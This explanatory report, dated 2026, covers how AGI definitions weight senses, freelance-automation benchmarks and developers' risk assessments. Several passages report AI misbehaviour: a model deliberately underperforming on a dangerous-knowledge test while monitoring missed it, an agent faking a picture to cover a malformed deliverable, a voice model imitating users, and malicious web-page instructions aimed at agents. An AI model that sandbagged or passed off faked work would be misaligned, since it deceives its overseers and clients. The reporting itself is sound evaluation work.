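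Image input can make some difference to scores on three tests that make up 30% of the index. Models that accept images receive them with GDP.pdf and with some questions in HLE-Diamond, a revised selection from Humanity's Last Exam, and can open image files in AA-Briefcase. But much of the content in these tests is text. In GDP.pdf, for example, a model without image input still gets all the text that software can extract from the pages, so it mainly loses the charts and layout.

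## Definitions of general intelligence that count senses and actions

Some measures of general intelligence, unlike the Artificial Analysis index, include separate points for sight and hearing. Closing a modality gap can therefore count as progress on one measure but not on another.

People argue most about whether to count senses and actions when they discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as people across a broad range of tasks. Researchers and companies define AGI differently, and only some of their definitions include senses or physical skills.

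### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. It adapts its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental tests people tend to do well on together. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

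| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
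| Total | 27 | 57 | +30 |

Vision and hearing account for ten of the 30 points. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) lists image and audio support among GPT-5's main improvements, along with mathematics and the ability to take in more text at once. Khoja is also a co-author of the definition. The list omits reasoning, which rose by seven points, more than any other ability.

Most of the measured progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 doesn't depend on counting the senses. Without vision and hearing, GPT-4 scores 27 of 80 points (34%) and GPT-5 scores 47 (59%), a rise of 25 percentage points instead of 30. GPT-5's two extra points for working memory also depend on its senses, because they came from remembering images and linking information across modalities. If the memory tests for sights and sounds are also removed, the scores are 37.5% and 62.5%, again a rise of 25 points.

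At least 30 of the 100 points still require sight or hearing: 20 for the two abilities themselves, eight within working memory and two for reasoning puzzles shown as pictures. A text-only model could therefore score at most 70%, however well it reasoned. Fast use of a mouse pointer is worth one point. Physical skills are worth nothing, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure only mental abilities.

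Newer models have no official scores. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Which system earned the points

GPT-5 can't have earned most of its ten points for vision and hearing by itself, because it couldn't accept sound and returned only text. Four of the points were for transcribing speech, two for a natural-sounding voice and two for generating images. Other models that OpenAI offered alongside GPT-5 in ChatGPT must have supplied these abilities.

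GPT-4 scored zero for vision, but the image-reading version that OpenAI released in 2023 would probably have earned the same two points for perception as GPT-5. A model gets those points for proficiency at any one of five tasks, such as captioning a photograph.

The senses contribute much less to the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 when the same rule applies to both models. If only the models' own abilities count, GPT-4 has about 29 points and GPT-5 about 49, and the entire rise comes from the other eight abilities. If everything in ChatGPT counts, GPT-4 should also get some credit for the speech models that OpenAI added in September 2023, so the senses contribute fewer than ten points.

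The same choice would affect GPT-6 Astra's score. The model can't process audio or generate images by itself, so it could score at most 85% unless the testers also counted OpenAI's voice and image models.

The scoring rules can also hide progress. A model gets the two points for visual reasoning only if it is proficient at every skill tested, with scores above 80% on five benchmarks. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-4o scored 43.8% on part of SPACE, the benchmark for spatial reasoning. GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people averaged 88.9%. Despite this large improvement, GPT-5 earned no points for visual reasoning.

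### Averages, floors and other weights

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight because they don't know which matter most in an AI system. People who are good at unfamiliar reasoning problems tend to do well on other mental tests, but the same may not be true of AI. The researchers say other weights could be reasonable, and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

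*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten scores, because strong abilities can hide missing ones. A stricter method would multiply the scores together and take the tenth root, which gives zero if any score is zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, even with sight and hearing added, because neither can store long-term memories.

Researchers at Google DeepMind also pay attention to the weakest abilities. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe generality as a floor, a basic level of ability above which a model may have much stronger skills. They also propose a measure of how uneven, or "jagged", a model's abilities are. It starts by comparing each score with those of people:

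z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They suggest capping z, for example at ±3, so that one extreme result doesn't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z values, so a model with the same z on everything has an index of zero, whether it is better or worse than people.

Suppose a model has a z of 2 on nine abilities and −3 on hearing, because it can't accept sound. Its developer then adds hearing, also at a z of 2.

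| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average z | 1.5 | 2 |
| Lowest z | −3 | 2 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.5 | 0 |

The other nine abilities haven't changed. The average rises modestly and the lowest score rises hugely. If hearing weren't on the list, none of the three numbers would change.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the jaggedness index by comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro on two tests. Between the two models, z rose from 1.99 to 2.29 on a maths contest and from −1.02 to 0.47 on ARC-AGI-1, which they use as a test of visual reasoning. The index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. Models usually receive the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as grids of numbers, so the drop may have little to do with improved visual ability.

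Other definitions give the senses and the body very different weights:

- The *Levels of AGI* framework, which Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, rates how well a system performs over a wide range of non-physical tasks. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, calls that range vague compared with a list of ten abilities. Without a fixed list, the weight of hearing depends on which tasks the tester picks. Google DeepMind has since divided AGI into ten cognitive dimensions for testing, according to 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*.
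- *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure of generality in which sensorimotor ability, meaning perception and movement working together, counts for half. A system that was perfect at language, mathematics and reasoning but had no such ability would score 50%.
- *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces the ten abilities to two groups, one for acquired knowledge and one for reasoning, and puts vision and hearing in neither.
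- ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can learn, as efficiently as a person. Taken literally, that includes cooking and playing the violin, though ARC Prize's own games test neither sight nor movement.
- OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under this definition, a sense matters as far as paid work requires it.

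The effect of adding robot control therefore ranges from nothing, under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, to as much as half the total.

### The claim that the AGI era has begun

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked AGI to computer use when the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called computer use a particularly important part of what was new. He also said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived.

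AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither of them gave a definition or a test. Both also had a commercial interest, since Brockman was launching a product and Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) reports that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". AGI was once a contractual trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer was.

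The importance of computer use depends heavily on the definition of general intelligence. Under OpenAI's charter it could be decisive, because so much office work happens on a screen. Hendrycks and colleagues allot one point to pointer speed, and computer use could earn further credit only through abilities such as visual reasoning and planning. Brockman's case is incomplete even under the charter, because Astra completed fewer than half of the office workflows in AutomationBench, and trials on paid work test the charter's standard more directly than the benchmark does.

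Models had also been getting steadily better at computer use for almost two years before Astra. Astra may well have been the best at it in September 2026, but there is no natural starting point for the AGI era in that progress.

The result most favourable to Brockman is probably from the ARC-AGI-3 games. With both of OpenAI's harness settings on, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress towards general ability but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

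Other researchers objected that Brockman and Huang had generalised from too few tests. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definition. She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages and institutions and leaves out things like care and ethical judgement.

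### The case that senses are only channels

A person who loses their sight or hearing doesn't become less intelligent. A lawyer who goes blind can read a contract in braille or listen to it, and reason about it as well as before. On this view, a modality is a channel for getting information to the mind, and a model without audio input only needs a transcript.

Counting the senses as part of intelligence lowers the score of anyone who lacks one. A blind adult with full marks on everything else would score at most 84% under the rules of Hendrycks and colleagues, losing ten points for visual processing, four for visual working memory and two for reasoning puzzles shown as pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they wrote the rules to find gaps in AI systems, not to rank people, but the example still shows that a lower total does not necessarily mean weaker reasoning.

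Experiments support the channel view for some tasks. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models in 2025 did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles that involve finding the rule behind a pattern of shapes. Given text descriptions of the same puzzles, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. These models could evidently do the reasoning, unless the descriptions gave away part of the solution. Hendrycks and colleagues include picture versions of these puzzles in their reasoning score, so weak vision can lower a model's result on reasoning too.

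Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further and argues that AI became general when it learned language, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. His reasoning is that a model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word of any text, and people can then ask it in words to do almost anything. Musser notes that language doesn't have this role in people, since some who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't have separate parts for language and reasoning.

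The comparison with blind people is limited because they still learn about space by touching things, moving around and listening. Their abilities show that a mind can do without sight, but a text-only model lacks all the senses.

A model that can't see or move has a partial substitute, because it learns from text by people who can. In matched training runs by Wu and colleagues, adding pictures to the training data raised small models' scores by only a few points on spatial problems posed in words, so text had supplied most of their ability on those problems. But the test didn't cover problems that are hard to put into words.

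### The case that seeing, hearing and acting require their own reasoning

Some visual problems, such as recognising an object drawn from a new angle, are hard to give to a reasoner who can't see. Even a full list of coordinates would only turn the problem into one of geometry. Hearing and movement involve similar judgements. A listener has to tell from a short pause whether someone has finished speaking, and a waiter carrying a full tray has to keep correcting its tilt.

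A system that can't sense or act on its physical surroundings can't do much of what people do, including most nursing, cooking and repair work, even if it knows everything written about these jobs. Anyone who takes "general" to mean able to do most human tasks therefore has good reason to include these abilities in the definition.

GPT-5's profile gives this side some support. The model could accept images and scored seven out of ten for reasoning, but it scored zero for visual reasoning. If vision were only an input channel, the model should have reasoned about images nearly as well as about text. Khoja and Hiscott also report that the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. The models knew plenty of physics from text but could barely apply it to the videos.

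Defenders of the channel view can reply that the channel was poor. The models received images at limited resolution and videos at a few frames per second, so they may have had too little information to reason from. Khoja and Hiscott favour this explanation for puzzles. They describe an engineer who enlarged ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse. But an enlarged grid also has more cells to keep track of, so the drop could come from memory or reasoning as well as perception.

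The channel view is easier to defend for computer use, where models fail more often because of poor planning and checking than because of misplaced clicks. Planning and checking are useful in many kinds of work, so computer use seems to combine general skill with access. Controlling a robot hand depends much more on skills that working with text doesn't exercise.

The two views fit different abilities within the same sense. Transcribing clear speech mostly passes information through a channel, while judging rhythm or rotating a shape also takes reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues give seven of their ten points for hearing to transcription and voice, so a model can earn most of the credit for hearing without learning to reason about sound.

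### Disagreements about facts and about words

Researchers can settle parts of this argument by experiment. They can test whether a model failed on a picture because of perception or reasoning, whether training a model on images improves its other abilities, and how much paid work it can complete without audio input or the ability to handle objects.

No experiment can show how much vision should count toward a total score, or whether a system that reasons brilliantly in text but can't see should be called AGI. People who agree on every test result can still disagree about these questions. ARC Prize and the consultancy Forrester cite the same two ARC-AGI-3 scores for Astra, but ARC Prize declines to call the model AGI, while Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* concludes that AGI is here. Forrester's definition requires self-learning, collaboration and tool-building,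 but not the ability to see, hear or move.

Such a choice can still suit one purpose better than another. Morris and colleagues recommend measuring mental abilities for tracking progress towards AGI, practical skills for choosing a product and, for making policy, the tasks people actually use AI for. Someone forecasting jobs in call centres should give hearing and speech a lot of weight, but they matter very little to someone who wants help with a mathematical proof.

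## Trials on paid and professional work

Trials on paid work test whether a model can combine its abilities to produce a result that someone would buy. A client who commissions a video advertisement, for example, wants a finished video and doesn't care whether the model can produce video natively.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how much freelance work AI agents can do from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI ran the study. They bought past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and added some from elsewhere, for a total of 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

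The projects cover 23 categories, including 3D modelling, architecture, animation, game development and audio production. The researchers left out work that requires physical labour, a team or conversation with the client. They also dropped the content writing category because AI could already do many of those projects. The index therefore over-represents work that produces something other than text, and models would probably score higher on a random sample of freelance jobs.

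People do all the grading. They compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers tried detailed checklists first, but an agent's design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, though Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work improves and its faults become harder to spot.

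In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). These were cheaper than average and made up 1.2% of the total value. The researchers categorized the graders' written reasons from about 400 evaluations. Some deliverables had more than one problem.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
| --- | --- |
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
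| Files that didn't match each other | 14.8% |

Agents sent an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, childlike drawings made of basic shapes, and pictures of a house that changed from one view to the next. They did better at sound effects for a retro video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

Missing outputs can't explain most of these failures, because several agents had tools for generating images, speech and video and still failed about 98% of the time or more. GPT-5 completed four projects with those tools and a command line, and two in a computer-use setup without them. The setups also differed in other ways, and a difference of two projects could easily be due to chance.

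The quality of the tools was part of the problem. The agents' video generator, Veo 3, made eight-second clips, so the agents had to plan and join many of them to make a longer film. Mazeika and colleagues also found that many agents couldn't check their own work, especially in architecture and games, where checking requires viewing the result from several sides or playing it.

### The rise from 2.5% to 41.3%

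The middle rows of the table below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November scores come from Anthropic. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
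| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The harness improved much between the first row and the second. In 2025 the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate, and the computer-use agents had a default limit of one hour. By mid-2026 each model had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 ($150 for Fable 5) and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs for 3D design, video, audio and documents. A second agent played a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that this loop improved results, but it didn't publish a run of an old model in the new harness, so it's unclear how much of the early rise comes from better conditions.

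The gain from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is more striking because it took only about ten weeks. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort and the other models at their highest available setting, so extra reasoning effort is unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's lead. Anthropic's table doesn't list the harness or budget for each run, and differences in either could explain part of the lead.

### Code in place of a missing output

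*Behold Mythos!* lists text as Fable 5's only output. Fable 5.2 almost certainly still outputs only text, and makes its animations and sound by writing code. The automation rate therefore more than doubled without any sign of a new native output.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, had early access to Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (2026), he describes several games that Fable 5 built. Because Claude can't generate images, Fable 5 made every picture and 3D object "with math alone". Five months later, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make. He reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that it produced a film from that single prompt, at about the level of a human expert working only in code.

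A program can describe almost anything that follows rules. To animate a truck crossing the screen, the model writes its position as a function of time, and the computer draws 30 frames for every second. Sound works the same way. A recording is a list of numbers, usually 44,100 per second, and this formula produces the note A:

sample(n) = volume · sin(2π · 440 · n / 44,100)

The model builds 3D objects by combining simple shapes. One project in the index is to replace an engagement ring's rectangular stone with a marquise cut, a pointed oval. The overlap of two circles has that outline, so the model can start the stone with a few lines of code.

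This route avoids some of the failures of 2025. A video made in code can be any length. A house built as a 3D model stays consistent from every angle, whereas an image generator may draw a different house for each view. The client also gets a file that a designer can edit. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 instead used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model it delivered was malformed and had no surface textures.

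Code is a poor way to produce faces, natural voices and realistic film, and using it doesn't make the work well crafted. The Center for AI Safety judged Fable 5's ring far better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs that hold the stone were crude. Another project was an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, which supplied the voice-over. The newer models' flat, simple animation was smoother and better timed, but a client still wouldn't have accepted Fable 5's version.

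A missing input also limits how a model can check and correct its work. Claude accepts images, so it can look at a draft of its ring and correct it. Fable 5.2 probably can't accept audio, so it would have to write a soundtrack without hearing it. It can measure the volume or plot the sound as a picture, but it can't judge from these whether a melody is pleasant.

Better code for visual work may explain a good part of the jump from 17.9% to 41.3%, although there is little direct evidence. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports results on 55 tasks that involved building interactive 3D scenes. Opus 5.5 scored 1,202, which is 69 points lower. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means people would prefer Fable 5.2's scene about 60% of the time. This is a modest lead, given that Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5.

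### The bottleneck view

A small lead in quality can produce a large lead in finished jobs if one weak step was spoiling the whole result. Mollick argued in *The Shape of AI*, a late 2025 essay in One Useful Thing, that AI abilities are jagged and a job goes only as well as its worst part allows. When a developer fixes that part, all the work that depended on it becomes possible at once.

His main example is slides. Language models had been able to summarise a book for over a year, but they had to build the slides in code, and the results were dull. In November 2025, Google released a much better image generator, Nano Banana Pro, and its NotebookLM app began to draw each slide as a complete picture. The slides improved suddenly, although the summarising had hardly changed. This is an access gain on the output side, though users couldn't edit the pictures.

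A bottleneck can lie outside both reasoning and modality. In another of Mollick's examples, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 medical reviews in two days, work that would traditionally take about 12 person-years. The system couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data. Those gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but because of them a person still had to finish the job.

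The arithmetic is simple if a job has five steps and the client rejects it when any one of them fails:

chance of acceptance = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p₅

If a job requires five steps to succeed, and four have a 90% success rate while the fifth has 10%, the client accepts 7% of the jobs. Raising the weak step to 90% increases acceptance to 59%, while making one of the strong steps perfect would add less than a point. But a jump in acceptance doesn't prove that a single weak step had been limiting it. If all five steps improve together from 71% to 84%, acceptance rises from 18% to 42%, which is almost exactly the change from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

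The Remote Labor Index partly tests whether missing outputs were the only bottleneck in 2025. If they were, the agents with image, speech and video generators should have done well, but they didn't. Mollick could reply that those generators weren't good enough, since image generators had existed for years before Nano Banana Pro made picture slides practical.

GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to reconcile with the view that one missing output is usually the obstacle. OpenAI reports that it scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, which tests building machine parts in code, so its basic 3D modelling is excellent. OpenAI also offers the model an image generator as a tool. Yet it failed almost four fifths of the freelance projects. Many of the projects don't involve 3D work, but if the view were right, a model with these strengths should have done better. More likely, most projects include several steps that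 the model does poorly, so fixing one still leaves others that can make the project fail.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, and marked the results against a list of what an employee's work must achieve. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and a manager would have rejected or revised the models' work on every one of those tasks. Epoch AI removed one narrow task, making basic charts, from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

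That gain came when quality passed a threshold, without a new modality. More demanding graphics still fell below that threshold. Given many examples of Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a chart, while a human designer made a clean and simple one. The model could evidently draw every element it needed, so the fault lay in its design choices.

### AutomationBench and RoboDojo

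AutomationBench and RoboDojo help narrow down what improved in Fable 5.2, because neither requires the model to make pictures or sound. The table also includes a chart-reading test and the long office projects from AA-Briefcase. All the scores come from Anthropic.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
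| AutomationBench | 31.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| RoboDojo Sim | 27.6% | 39.4% | 29.8% | 64.9% |
| Chartography (charts, no tools) | 44.8% | 64.4% | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 1669 | 1800 | 1569 | 1785 |

AutomationBench tests agents on business workflows that run across several apps, which the agents operate through structured requests instead of clicks. For example, a customer might email to ask for a later delivery. The agent would have to find the order, check the company's rules, change the date and tell the right colleague, without altering anything else. Success depends on following instructions through many steps.

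Fable 5.2 scored 20 points higher than Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench, so it improved at more than visual work. But that improvement may not explain its higher score on freelance projects. Fable 5.1 had already gained 14 points on AutomationBench over Fable 5, which scored 17.4%, yet its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was only about two points higher. Similarly, Opus 5.5 scored 11 points higher than Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench but completed only eight more freelance projects.

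RoboDojo tests whether a model can control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. A harness turns the model's text into movements. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, according to which Fable 5.2 beat other frontier models on the same harness and also beat most AI systems built specifically for robots. Anthropic also describes real robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap under the model's control, and says the model does better even on robotics tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for.

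The improvement may have the same cause as the rise on freelance projects, since both kinds of work require a model to picture objects in space and correct its work after looking at it. It may not carry over to kitchen robots, which must react to a slipping plate faster than a large model can usually respond.

Better vision alone can't explain Fable 5.2's result on the freelance projects. Fable 5.2 reads charts far better than Fable 5.1, but GPT-6 Astra reads them nearly as well as Fable 5.2 and completed half as many projects. Fable 5.2's lead also doesn't extend to AA-Briefcase, where head-to-head ratings put it slightly behind Opus 5.5. These results are consistent with Fable 5.2 having become much better at planning, building and checking spatial or visual work in code, while improving less across a broader range of work.

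### Agents in everyday use

Users give agents unfamiliar software, vague instructions and tasks with no prepared answer. Their reports are less controlled than benchmarks, but they can reveal problems that benchmark designers didn't think to test.

The blogger Pawel Jozefiak, who runs a personal agent built on Claude models, tried the new Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026) called GPT-6 Astra "a generation ahead at using my computer" compared with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's results on OSWorld 2.1 favor Fable 5.1, 83.5% to 79.5%. Speed could explain the disagreement, because OpenAI had just made both the model and its harness faster. A user who waits for each click notices the difference, but a partial score on OSWorld doesn't measure speed. One person's impression may also depend on which programs they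 use.

UX Tigers, a site about user experience, describes a larger study of Perplexity Computer, an agent that carries out whole workflows. Tasks took an average of 269 minutes for people who used AI search and did the rest by hand, and 36 minutes with the agent. The result is weak evidence about computer use, because the agent may do much of its work by searching and writing code, and the study's figures don't separate those methods from clicking.

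In Mollick's tests, Fable 5.2 read the code of the two programs that control a tiny USB keyboard with a few lights and a knob, then wrote six working games for it. It showed a different kind of weakness when he asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it hadn't noticed the problems itself.

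The same thing happened on a larger scale when Mollick put a group of Fable 5.2 agents to work on 3D worlds. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) reports that the agents built 328 worlds in two days, of uneven quality and often on the same themes. Mollick told them to stop starting new ones and polish what they had. Within days, they had set up a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules. The agents could already produce the worlds, and adding another output modality would not have helped them decide when to stop.

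### Useful work and general capability

The Remote Labor Index is direct evidence of usefulness, because a model that completes 99 projects to a client's standard can do work that people were paid for. The 41.3% success rate overstates the model's usefulness if someone has to check every deliverable to find the good ones, and understates it if a designer can fix a deliverable that narrowly fails in ten minutes.

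AI graders can't yet do that checking. The Center for AI Safety built one and set its threshold using human grades of earlier models. The grader then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people had accepted 6.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress, but it badly overstated how much of the work was usable. This is probably because a grader has to open the files in professional software and inspect them, a skill that the agents doing the work also lack.

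It is harder to say whether a higher automation rate means greater general capability. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all remote work, without having been trained narrowly for these projects, would probably have general skills and could learn new jobs as they appear. The argument is much weaker at an automation rate of 41.3%. The 56 extra projects that Fable 5.2 completed could be spread across all 23 categories or come mainly from 3D modelling, animation and web design. Scores for each category would show whether the improvement was broad or specialised, but Anthropic's table gives only the total.

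The projects also don't fall on a single scale of difficulty. METR bases its time horizons on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, but on the Remote Labor Index, success stays level or rises slightly with the hours a professional needed. Models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet can't transcribe a short piece of music or test a game by playing it in real time. These failures look like modality gaps, since transcription needs hearing and game testing needs continuous sight and fast reactions. Closing them would make a model useful to more clients even if it reasoned no better.

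A model can also become more capable in general without becoming good enough for a particular employer. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on Epoch AI's tasks (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

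## Risk assessments after a model gains a new ability

A model can do damage even if its work wouldn't meet an employer's standard, so developers also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They publish the results in a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. A new input or tool may make a model better at something dangerous, or it may only extend an existing skill to more people and systems.

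### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

Developers first define how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic has used numbered AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards.

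Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so developers test related skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of laboratory knowledge, each with a threshold based on experts' scores.

| Test | Bar | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
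| Knowledge that scientists rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra often declines such questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether it knows the answer, so OpenAI also calculates a cautious score that counts every refusal as correct. With that score, Astra is above the bar on three tests instead of two. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology, trained it to refuse dangerous requests, added monitors that block harmful answers, and gave vetted researchers a separate form of access.

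### How a missing tool or input can hide a danger

Suppose that 40% of the virology questions can't be answered without their image. A text-only model that gets 45% of the other questions right would score 27% overall, below the bar of 31%. If its developer adds image input and the model does equally well on the image questions, its score rises to 45%. This access gain puts the model above the bar, even though it has learned no virology. A user could already have described the images in words, so the old score understated the danger.

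Developers therefore try to test a model with the tools a user could give it. OpenAI still treats its results as a "lower bound", because a better harness, further training or a longer run might bring out more ability. A model could also hide what it can do. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and the first layer of OpenAI's usual monitoring caught almost none of this deliberate underperformance.

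Some scores are too high. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. On a version with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, it scored 39.0% according to OpenAI's launch table and 31.5% according to a later appendix to the system card. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on this version, so Astra was clearly better even when it couldn't rely on memory.

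### Speech, computer use and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI and Anthropic published risk assessments with three earlier launches that added a modality or a tool.

| Launch | Main new risks | Thresholds reassessed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's speech, August 2024 | Imitating voices, identifying speakers, emotional reliance | Biology, cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy | Medium, because of persuasion in text |
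| Claude's computer use, October 2024 | Malicious instructions on web pages, spam, fraud | Anthropic's thresholds for catastrophic risk | Stayed at level 2 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Malicious instructions, with access to a user's accounts; costly mistakes | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |

Speech could have made GPT-4o more persuasive, since people respond to tone of voice. OpenAI tested this on more than 3,800 people in the United States. GPT-4o's recordings changed political opinions 78% as much as recordings of people did, and conversations with it had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the risk from persuasion by voice Low. The model's overall rating was Medium because persuasion by text, which language models could already do, barely reached that level. OpenAI has since removed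 persuasion from its risk framework.

The thresholds didn't cover most of the risks that speech added. For example, in rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began to imitate the user's voice. OpenAI responded with a program that checks whether the model is still speaking in one of its preset voices.

Anthropic argued in October 2024 that computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, which would make it an access gain. It reassessed the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with computer use and kept the model at AI Safety Level 2. It also thought it safer to introduce computer use while models were fairly weak than to first add it to a dangerous one.

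Anthropic first applied level 3 safeguards seven months later, with Claude Opus 4, as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested the safety of that model's computer use separately, so computer use doesn't appear to have caused the move to level 3.

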